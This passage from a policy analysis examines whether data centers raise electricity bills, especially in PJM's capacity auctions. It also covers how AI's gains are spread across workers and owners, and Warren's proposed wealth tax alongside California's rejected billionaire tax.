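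The range is wide because there is no public data on how much of their capacity data centers use, and the researchers had to estimate the size of about a third of the sites. The model covers the cost of running power plants, not of building plants or power lines. By 2028, Kay and colleagues expect wholesale prices to be about 20 percent higher with moderate construction, and 50 percent higher if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily. On the same rough conversion, bills would rise by 6 to 25 percent. In theory, new demand could raise or lower total bills, but they calculate that it would lower them only if fixed costs made up a very high share of the bill.

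### The bill in the mid-Atlantic

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM runs auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every plant that wins receives the auction price, so extra demand raises payments to old plants as well as new ones.

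Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion, or 174 percent, to the cost of the auction for the year that began in June 2025. They accounted for about 7.9 gigawatts of the demand in PJM's forecast, only around 5 percent of its summer peak. Spare capacity had become so scarce that a small addition to demand greatly increased the price.

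Data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions, or 46 percent of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the added cost came to $11.11 per megawatt-hour of wholesale power, about a tenth of the full price. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay roughly $10 more a month if its utility passed on the whole amount. Data centers already cost every customer in the region 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the same rate that Salinas's tax would charge data centers alone.

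About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction came from sites that hadn't been built yet, Utility Dive reported. PJM buys capacity years ahead based on forecasts, and customers pay for it even if the forecast is wrong. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction, due in December, until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

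Data centers explain only part of the increase in PJM's prices. Wholesale power cost 50 percent more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and about three-fifths of the rise came from the price of energy itself, which spiked in January. The monitor's $11.11 covers only the capacity auctions, so it leaves out any effect data centers had on energy prices. The calculation also assumes that the other bids would have been the same without data centers. But lower prices might have led some owners to close old plants, which would have made capacity scarcer anyway.

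Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM more than the data centers. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be right, because a badly designed auction can turn modest growth in demand into a huge price increase, and the design would have mattered less without that growth.

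High prices should attract new power plants and eventually bring prices down, but in PJM this is happening slowly. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Jersey's utility regulator expects obstacles outside the market to keep new supply from arriving fast enough. PJM forecasts that its summer peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030. City Journal's call to make energy projects easier to build therefore directly addresses the slow arrival of new supply.

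### The rest of the country

Price increases look much smaller in national averages. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in its July update that residential rates rose 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones (Utility Dive, 2026). After inflation, the average price for all customers was only 3 percent higher than in 2019, and most of that increase came in 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University, attributes the faster rise in 2025 to various regional causes, not only to growing demand. Berkeley Lab's researchers also point to equipment costs, an aging grid and clean-energy requirements.

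The Institute for Energy Research, a group that favors free markets in energy, goes further and concludes that data centers are not responsible for higher rates. Its study, *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?* (Pyle and Simmons 2026), compares all 50 states. In 2025, electricity prices averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the other forty. In states where electricity sales grew quickly between 2015 and 2025, prices rose by an average of 20 percent, compared with 39 percent in states where sales grew slowly or fell. Independent Women, a conservative group, cited this study to rebut Warren's op-ed.

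The second comparison is good evidence that growing demand doesn't have to raise prices, and it fits the example in which a new customer shares the network's cost. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, notes that Berkeley Lab found a similar pattern except in the PJM region. But high prices could also cause slow growth, because they lead people to use less electricity and factories to go elsewhere. Expensive states would then have slow growth in sales even if growth did nothing to lower prices.

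The comparison of price levels is much weaker. Pyle and Simmons acknowledge that companies look for states with cheap power when they build data centers. If prices in such a state rise after the data centers arrive, they may end up near the national average, and a comparison made in 2025 would miss the increase. Their figures on price increases slightly favor Warren's position. Prices rose 36.3 percent over ten years in the ten leading data center states and 28.1 percent elsewhere. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven if data centers had no effect, so it is weak evidence of a link, but the figures don't justify saying that the data "firmly rejects" one.

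Average prices can also change differently from household prices. The prices of a little over 14 cents appear to cover all customers, including factories and data centers. If households buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 15 cents and a new data center buys 5 billion at 8 cents, the state's average price falls to 12.7 cents, even though households still pay 15 cents.

Comparing states also misses costs that they share. A data center in Virginia raises the price of capacity across much of PJM, so a customer in Maryland pays for it too. The study also counts buildings without regard to size, so a small server site has the same weight as a one-gigawatt campus. Most of its ten-year period came before the AI boom.

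A Georgia Tech working paper described by E3 avoids some of these problems by studying smaller areas. It found a small average increase in retail rates in a group of American counties after their first data center arrived. Overall, the evidence supports Warren's claim for the mid-Atlantic, where the effect is large enough to notice on a bill, but so far not for the country as a whole.

### Would an excise tax lower bills?

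Warren's tax would not change utility rates, so it could help with bills only if Congress returned the money to customers. Split equally, the revenue from Salinas's one-cent tax would give each American household about $13 a year. Data centers may already be adding about $120 a year in capacity costs to the bill of a PJM household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. On the earlier estimate, the one-cent tax would also cut computing by only about 1 percent, too little to relieve the grid.

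Whether the tax is justified as compensation depends on what kind of cost data centers impose. When a large new buyer drives up the market price of power, customers lose roughly what the owners of power plants gain. A new steel mill would have the same effect, and economists don't usually consider that effect a reason for a tax. But when a utility builds a line for one data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, the data center pays less than the cost of serving it, and its owner has too little reason to choose a location that is cheaper to serve. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told PolitiFact that utilities generally spread such costs among all their customers.

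A flat tax is a poor way to correct this. In the example where the data center adds $400 million of network costs, it pays $233 million toward the network at the new rate of 11.7 cents, and other customers pay the remaining $167 million. A one-cent tax on its 2 billion kilowatt-hours would raise $20 million, about an eighth of the shortfall, and none of it would go to those customers. A data center that added only $100 million of costs would owe the same tax, even though it had lowered everyone's rates. The tax also doesn't depend on when a data center uses power. An operator that switches off its computers when the grid is under strain saves other customers money, but would owe almost as much as one that never does.

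### Making data centers pay their own way

State regulators can put data centers in a separate customer class and charge them for the equipment they need. If the data center in the example paid the whole $400 million, everyone else's charge would stay at 10 cents. This approach works best with a minimum payment, so that the data center still owes money if it uses less power than expected or shuts down.

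Oregon was the first state to create a separate rate class for data centers, according to Introl's *PJM's $100 Billion Rate Shock*. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved a rate class for the largest customers of Dominion Energy, the state's main utility. From January 2027, a new customer needing at least 25 megawatts must sign a 14-year contract. It must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity it reserves and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if it uses less.

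Separate rates can't fully protect households from PJM's auctions, because a utility with no data centers still has to pay the higher price for capacity. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to remove data centers from the regular auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one. In January, the Trump administration and a bipartisan group of governors backed a related plan for an emergency auction in which technology companies would bid on 15-year contracts for new power plants, according to Axios' *Power prices are rising* (2026).

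Companies have also promised to pay voluntarily. According to AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, when President Trump called on them in January to "pay their own way," Microsoft pledged not to let its data centers raise electricity rates or to seek property tax breaks. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to build, bring or buy the power their new data centers need and to pay to connect them.

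The pledge covers the right costs, but it is voluntary, and a customer whose bill rises can't enforce it. Its value also depends on where the power comes from. A company that pays for a new plant adds to supply, but one that buys power from an existing nuclear plant may leave too little for other customers.

| Approach | Where the money goes | Effect on household bills | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
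| Excise tax on electricity | The Treasury | Almost none unless Congress returns the money | Ignores what each site costs the grid |
| Separate rates for large users | The utility | Keeps the cost of new lines off other customers' bills | Can't hold down a regional capacity price |
| Separate capacity auction | Power plants that serve data centers | Could lower the capacity price for everyone else | New plants take years to build |
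| Company pledges | Power plants and utilities | Depends on whether companies keep their word | Customers can't enforce them |

Separate rates and a separate auction would help households more than Warren's tax, and City Journal would have less reason to object to them. Charging data centers for the costs they impose on the grid still makes computing more expensive, in some places by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour. But it doesn't penalize sites that add little to those costs, and it gives companies a reason to build there.

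### The moratoriums

Anger about electricity bills has helped turn a dispute over rates into a movement to stop data center construction. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a statewide pause on large data centers. She said their development "threatens to hike up utility bills" and deplete natural resources, according to ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026).

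Governor Kathy Hochul's order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for projects that need more than 50 megawatts. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act by executive order (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). She says she wants to write rules that protect ratepayers before construction resumes. She also plans to seek repeal of the sales tax exemptions for massive data centers (Governor Kathy Hochul's office, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

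No other state had followed New York by late July. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centers, but most restrictions in force were local. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, while governors and lawmakers in other states were hesitant to copy New York. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a nationwide pause.

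New York may soon go further than its moratorium. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill to regulate data centers strictly was on its way to Hochul's desk at the beginning of December, with support from environmental advocates and many upstate residents. The bill's terms may matter more to households than the moratorium does, because the moratorium prevents new grid costs only while it lasts and also keeps out data centers that would have helped pay for the existing network. In July, more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were waiting to connect to New York's grid.

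The Manhattan Institute's writers responded to the pause by defending construction and questioning the movement behind the bans. The institute's newsletter highlighted a City Journal article by Stu Smith, who traces much of the organizing to the Democratic Socialists of America. He argues that the movement owes its success more to data centers becoming a symbol of wider anxieties about capitalism and technology than to any problem with the buildings themselves. City Journal's Mark Mills expects natural gas to provide most of the electricity for data centers at first, followed by nuclear energy.

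Smith is probably right that some opponents would object to data centers no matter how much the centers paid for power. But one of his examples is the DSA's Washington chapter, which blames data centers in Maryland and Virginia for rising utility costs. According to McCullough, the District's utility regulator and Maryland's consumer advocate also name data centers as one cause. The activists may want public ownership of the grid for other reasons, but their complaint about bills has a factual basis.

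City Journal made a better argument in May, when it said the backlash against data centers was disconnected from the policies that govern their effects. Rates, contracts and auction rules, which a ban doesn't change, largely determine whether a data center raises or lowers its neighbors' power prices.

Allison Schrager, a senior fellow at the institute, argued against bans on economic grounds in Bloomberg Opinion. She calls them "friction," which slows growth, and argues that a state gains little control over AI by refusing data centers because another state will build them. Her point about relocation also applies to electricity bills. A Maryland county that turns away a data center avoids its noise and local power lines. But if the company builds in Ohio instead, the data center still adds to demand in PJM's auction, and the county's residents can still pay more for capacity.

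## Would wider use of AI spread its gains or concentrate them?

People can share in AI's gains by using it, by earning more at work because of it, or by owning part of a company that profits from it. City Journal's evidence is about use and performance at work, which may lead to higher pay. Warren worries mostly about ownership. Both can be right, since Google's search engine is free and has billions of users, yet it also made its founders two of the richest people in the world.

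### The early studies

In City Journal, Arm and Speer argue that AI "disperses capability," citing four studies of people at work. All four used models from 2023 or earlier, which today's models far surpass.

The largest study followed about 5,200 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave them, in stages, an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour (15 percent in the version of the paper published in 2025). The gain was 34 percent for the least experienced and least skilled agents and close to zero for the best.

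The assistant had learned from the company's chat records, so it passed the best agents' habits on to newcomers. That spreads capability, as City Journal claims. But the company controlled the assistant, and the researchers noted that the company didn't pay the best agents extra for the knowledge their chats supplied. The researchers measured the agents' output and had no evidence that newcomers earned more.

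Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and wrote better, and the weakest writers improved most. In the programming study, 95 freelancers built a simple web server, and those with GitHub's AI assistant finished 56 percent faster. Researchers from GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, which sell the assistant, helped run the experiment. Both studies used brief, self-contained tasks that required no knowledge of a particular employer's business.

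In the fourth study, researchers gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The quality of their work rose by about a third on suitable tasks, and the lowest scorers gained the most. Arm and Speer include the word "suitable" but don't mention the other half of the experiment, in which consultants worked on a business problem designed to be beyond GPT-4. Those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

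Everyone in these studies already had work to do, so the results don't show whether employers will hire as many people. If each agent resolves 14 percent more issues, a support center that needed 100 agents can do the same work with 88. It might keep all 100 if better service brings in more customers. It might also pay less for experience, because a newcomer with the assistant can do much of what a veteran does. The pay gap between them would then narrow partly because the veteran earns less.

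### What later studies found

Newer research on programmers mostly supports the claim that AI raises output. In experiments with almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR repeated the study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI. The estimate was very uncertain, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence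 about today's tools, and experienced workers may now gain as well.

Studies of employment are less encouraging for newcomers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in August 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found a similar pattern at firms that had adopted generative AI, which employed fewer junior workers mainly because they hired fewer.

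Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies could explain part of this. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firms to rule out some of these other causes, but they couldn't run an experiment. Economists at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment hadn't risen among the most exposed workers, although companies seemed to be hiring fewer young people into those occupations. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that wages were holding up best in exposed occupations where experience matters a lot.

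These findings are compatible with the early studies. AI can help new employees learn faster and also lead employers to hire fewer of them. City Journal is right about the people who get hired, but its four studies leave out those who don't. Young people who never get a first job also miss out on the experience that employers still pay for.

Better performance doesn't necessarily raise pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to administrative records through 2024. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. They estimated that workers received only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain as pay. Danish wages adjust slowly, so that share may rise later. For now, most of the gain goes to employers, their customers, or workers as a little free time.

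### Layoffs blamed on AI

Warren wrote that companies are laying off workers "in the name of AI." The usual source for such claims is a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21 percent, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that relays the firm's figures. That is 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

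Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because using AI makes the company look efficient. He may also avoid mentioning AI so as not to anger his staff. The count also excludes jobs that companies stop filling, where the research on young workers suggests AI has had the most effect.

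The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for about 8,700 cuts from August through October and for 20,992 in November alone. Employers can also announce cuts long before making them. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so some of those employees may keep their jobs for years or leave voluntarily.

Total job cuts fell 41 percent from 2025, but more than half of the fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped 92 percent after an exceptional year. Announced cuts in technology rose 16 percent, so the overall fall is weak evidence that AI is doing little harm.

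Even so, cuts blamed on AI average about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of the roughly 1.7 million people employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims of AI replacing workers en masse don't match the labor data.

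The cuts appear to be spreading to more industries. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said consumer-goods makers and insurers were citing AI in November, "not just technology companies." This is also diffusion, and it suggests that City Journal's preferred policy could bring more layoffs along with more output.

Warren's case for new spending depends on what happens if millions of people lose their jobs. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of taxes on labor and equipment support another part of her argument, expects AI to have a large effect on jobs, but not the one AI executives predict. He told the Washington Post that AI could definitely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. He considers it unrealistic that AI will do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Ten percent of American jobs is about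 16 million, though employers may not replace people in every job that AI can do.

### Who owns AI's profits?

Share ownership in the United States is far more unequal than wages. According to Federal Reserve figures for 2025, the richest 1 percent of households owned about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the richest 10 percent owned about 87 percent. The poorer half owned about 1 percent.

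If AI added $1 trillion to the value of these shares, the average household in the richest 1 percent would gain about $380,000, while the average in the poorer half would be about $150. These figures leave out workplace pensions, which are more evenly distributed, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Trillion-dollar gains are realistic. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth more than $5 trillion in October 2025, up from less than $500 billion three years earlier.

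The clearest example of new AI wealth is Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on November 19. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous company, at $83 a share, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026) reported that each of the seven founders was worth about $20 billion at that price.

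*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's other employees, about 5,300 people, held more than $44 million each on average, and that 598 of them had at least $100 million. At the end of the first day of trading, founders and employees together were worth about $433 billion, more than the poorest third of Americans combined. That comparison is a little misleading, because many people in the poorest third have debts that cancel out what they own. A few days later, the share price had fallen, and the founders and employees were worth around $350 billion.

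Wider use of AI helped create these fortunes. Anthropic's shares are likely to be worth more as more people and firms use its models, unless competition forces it to pass most of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. So wider use doesn't by itself answer Warren's worry about ownership, and it may well increase the concentration that worries her.

Some of this wealth may eventually serve other people. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business, a stake that Guggenheim puts at more than $180 billion. But the founders and the foundation decide where the money goes, while voters have at least some say over taxes.

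### The two warnings Warren quoted

Warren credited her two most alarming quotations to unnamed "tech executives". The warning about wealth concentration that would "break society" comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that he made it in a letter in January, ten months before a share sale brought his own fortune to about $21 billion.

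Amodei agrees with part of Warren's program. According to Fortune (2026), he favors a progressive tax, either a general one or one aimed at the very large profits he expects AI companies to make. He told other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." Unlike Warren's electricity tax, a tax on profits would apply only once an AI company was making money.

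Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an analysis of online conversations, describes the phrase "permanent underclass" as "unmoored from any one figure." Americans were using it about urban poverty decades before generative AI. In Silicon Valley, it came to mean people who would have no way to get ahead once machines could do their work, and it spread online partly as a joke. Kyle Chayka discussed it in The New Yorker, and many people associate the idea with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor.

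The fear is common in the industry. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, wrote that most people she knew in AI thought "the median person is screwed." Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) attributes the warning to Silicon Valley in general. Warren's attribution is therefore accurate for the first quotation and imprecise for the second. Neither quotation is evidence about the economy, since people who build AI may know what it can do without being good judges of how wages will respond.

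### Is labor's share falling?

If AI were moving income from workers to owners, the share of income that goes to wages and benefits, known as labor's share, should fall. Michel thinks this hasn't happened. He estimates that labor's share has stayed around 70 percent and points out that wages have risen more than 40 percent after inflation since the 1990s. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

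Much of the gap comes from definitions. Michel uses national income, which excludes the cost of equipment that wears out, while the bureau's measure of output includes it. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so heavy spending on them can reduce labor's share of output without making owners any richer. Michel's kind of measure is therefore better for judging who gains. But the bureau's figure is still reason for concern, because it shows that wages now cover a smaller part of what businesses produce. Most of the decline came before generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

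Labor's share is also a poor measure of the concentration Warren fears. When an Anthropic employee exercises stock options, government statisticians generally count the gain as wages, even though it comes from a rise in the company's value. The growing value of a founder's shares doesn't count at all, because national income excludes capital gains. Labor's share could therefore hold steady or even rise while a few thousand people became very rich.

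### Can small firms compete?

City Journal's strongest reply is that cheap AI weakens incumbents. Arm and Speer write that it "lets the small compete with the large." They borrow an example from venture capitalist Michael Bloch, who imagines a professional who loses her job to AI, uses AI to build a product her former employer had considered too minor, and soon earns more than before.

The example is plausible, but it describes one person who started early. If thousands of laid-off professionals can build the same product in a few weeks, they will compete and the price will fall. Customers would benefit, but most of the founders would earn little. The large company would still have its brand, its data and its existing customers, none of which AI makes cheaper to acquire.

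Evidence on small firms is thin, and some of it suggests that AI concentrates gains. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave half of them an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. In the United States, Tania Babina and colleagues found that companies investing in AI during the 2010s grew faster, and that the growth went mostly to firms that were already large. That was before generative AI, which a small firm can pay for monthly, but large American firms are still about twice as likely as small ones to use AI.

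The market for AI is concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Federal antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the squares of the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. The squares of these three companies' shares alone add up to about 2,770.

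What Ramp's customers pay for AI has fallen steeply this year even though the market is concentrated, and open models add to the competition. This supports City Journal, because falling prices pass much of AI's value on to users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2 percent of the total benefit from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, while consumers received almost all the rest.

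If AI follows that pattern, most of its benefits will go to people who own no shares in it. But 2 percent of an enormous benefit is still enough to create the fortunes that alarm Warren. Lower prices also don't make up for wages that have fallen further. And prices may not stay low, because some developers sell at a loss to win customers, and those that survive could charge more later if open models fall behind.

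### Do AI companies already pay?

City Journal also argues that AI companies already share their gains through taxes. Danny Crichton made this argument about Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pause data-center construction, listing employees' income tax, corporate tax, property taxes and utility fees in an article that a City Journal newsletter quoted. Broadband Breakfast describes data centers' sales and property taxes as significant but says they vary greatly by location. Several states exempt data centers from sales tax, and a developer without profits owes no federal corporate income tax.

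Crichton's point about employees is stronger than it may seem. Cameron calculated from the company's filings that Anthropic's employees held options and other equity worth close to $250 billion at the offering price. The law treats most gains of this kind as wages when employees exercise their options or receive their shares. At the top income tax rate of 37 percent, the federal government could collect about $90 billion, as much as Salinas's one-cent tax would raise in 50 years.

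The eventual total will be lower because some options qualify for a lower rate, employees will give some shares away, and the price may fall. Anthropic can also deduct what its employees receive, which could save it around $50 billion in corporate tax once it has enough profits. The Treasury would still have a large net gain.

Founders, by contrast, can put off the tax by not selling their shares. A founder with $20 billion of shares can pay less tax in a year than one of his engineers. Warren's wealth tax is meant to close this gap, which the taxes Crichton lists leave open.

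### Warren's wealth tax

Warren's bill would tax households 2 percent a year on net worth above $50 million, plus a 1 percent surcharge on net worth above $1 billion. The surcharge would rise to 4 percent if Congress also created a public health insurance program for everyone. The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on March 26, the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026).

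| Net worth | Tax each year |
|---|---|
| $44 million (the average Anthropic employee's stake) | Nothing |
| $100 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $19 million |
| $20 billion (an Anthropic founder's stake) | $589 million |

The seven founders of Anthropic would together owe about $4.1 billion a year, more than twice what Salinas expects to collect from all the data centers in the country. If they had already given away 80 percent of their shares, they would owe about $760 million.

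Saez and Zucman (2026), economists at the University of California, Berkeley, prepared the revenue estimate for Warren. They combined a Federal Reserve survey of household wealth with the Forbes list of billionaires and concluded that 260,000 families would pay a total of $514 billion in the first year. They expect the taxable wealth to grow by 4 percent a year, in line with the economy, which brings the ten-year total to $6.17 trillion.

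The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists child care, housing, paid leave and several other programs that the tax revenue could fund together. Much of that list differs from the jobs guarantee and universal health care in her op-ed, and Congress can't spend the same revenue twice.

CBS News' *As wealth taxes gain traction, Warren proposes levy on the ultra-rich* (2026) noted that the bill resembles one Warren introduced in 2021. The economists' estimate then was about $3 trillion. It has doubled largely because the rich have become richer, and much of their new wealth is in shares.

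### How much would people avoid?

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of avoidance. Saez and Zucman assume that wealthy families would reduce their bills by 15 percent, roughly the average of what four widely differing studies imply for a 2 percent tax. The table recalculates the first year's revenue using the studies' figures and, for simplicity, applies the same rate of avoidance to billionaires.

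| Evidence from | Fall in reported wealth for each 1% of tax | Share of a 2% tax avoided | First-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Denmark | 0.5% | 1% | $599 billion |
| Colombia | 2.5% | 5% | $574 billion |
| Switzerland | 28.5% | 57% | $260 billion |
| Saez and Zucman's assumption | 7.5% | 15% | $514 billion |

Saez and Zucman regard the Swiss result as an outlier. The Swiss researchers relied on small differences in tax rates, and banks in Switzerland don't routinely report people's assets to the tax authorities. Saez and Zucman are right to give the result less weight, but for some assets the United States may resemble Switzerland more than Denmark. American banks and brokers could report account values, but nobody could routinely report the value of a family company.

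Their estimate also assumes that Congress would not exempt any major type of asset. If it exempted farms or family businesses, for example, wealthy people would move money into them.

Other experts expect more avoidance. The Tax Foundation estimates that avoidance would cut the ten-year revenue of a different federal wealth tax from $4.4 trillion to $3.3 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *How to Tax the Rich*. The S Corporation Association's *Blood from a Stone* (2026) dismisses the $6 trillion estimate as money that "doesn't exist." The association lobbies for private companies whose owners personally pay the tax on company profits, and some of those owners would owe the wealth tax. Even on the Swiss evidence, though, the tax would raise about $3 trillion in ten years. The uncertainty is a good reason not to promise all $6.17 trillion to new programs, but it doesn't make the tax worthless.

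### Valuing a fortune and leaving the country

Tax officials can look up the price of a listed share, but most private companies have no market price. Anthropic had none until November 19. Even a listed company's value can change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and traded at about $88 a few days later. A founder's tax bill could have differed by a third depending on which price the law used.

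Someone whose wealth is all in one company would also have difficulty paying the tax. At 3 percent a year, a founder with no other assets would have to sell about a quarter of his shares over ten years. Warren may see this as a benefit because it would spread ownership, but the buyers would mostly be other investors. Founders could also lose control of their companies.

A wealth tax takes a larger share of modest returns than of high ones. A billionaire who earns 5 percent on bonds would lose about three-fifths of that return to a 3 percent tax, while one whose shares rose by 30 percent would lose a tenth.

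Leaving the country to avoid the tax would be expensive. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a billionaire would have to give up his citizenship to escape the tax. Warren's bill would then charge him 40 percent of his net worth. For someone with $20 billion, that is about $8 billion, or more than 13 years of the wealth tax. The S Corporation Association objects that the message is "now you can’t leave." The exit tax would strongly deter existing billionaires from leaving, but it might also lead ambitious foreigners to start companies elsewhere or avoid becoming citizens.

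The courts might block the tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which would mean higher rates in states with few rich residents. Lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax is direct, and the Supreme Court avoided the question when it ruled on a related tax in 2024.

### California's billionaire tax

California voters rejected a state wealth tax in November by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5 percent, mostly to make up for federal cuts to health care. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion.

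Opponents mainly argued that billionaires would leave California. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, started cutting ties with the state before the vote (ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026)). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he would stay for eight years and arranged with his company to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Joshua Rauh, an economist at the Hoover Institution, estimated that billionaires' departures would reduce the tax's revenue to about $40 billion, and that California would also lose the income tax they had been paying (Hoover Institution's *Why the Billionaire Wealth Tax Would Spell Disaster for California* (2026)).

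Billionaires leaving to avoid a tax are a much bigger problem for a state than for the federal government, because a billionaire can move from California to Texas, keep his citizenship and pay no exit tax. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed Proposition 40 because it would put California at a disadvantage, but he supports a national minimum tax. Proposition 40's result is therefore weak evidence about how Warren's tax would work, though it suggests that such a tax would be hard to pass.

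Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, and Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The $378 million that billionaires spent was less than 0.4 percent of what the union expected the tax to raise, so even a small chance of changing the result justified the cost. This supports the worry that billionaires can block taxes on their wealth. But the spending may not have decided the vote, since Newsom and Planned Parenthood also opposed the tax, and some voters doubted that a single payment would solve the state's budget problems.

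Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The ban doesn't bind Congress, and only another ballot measure can undo it. The union plans to try again in 2028 if legislators haven't found another way to pay for health care.

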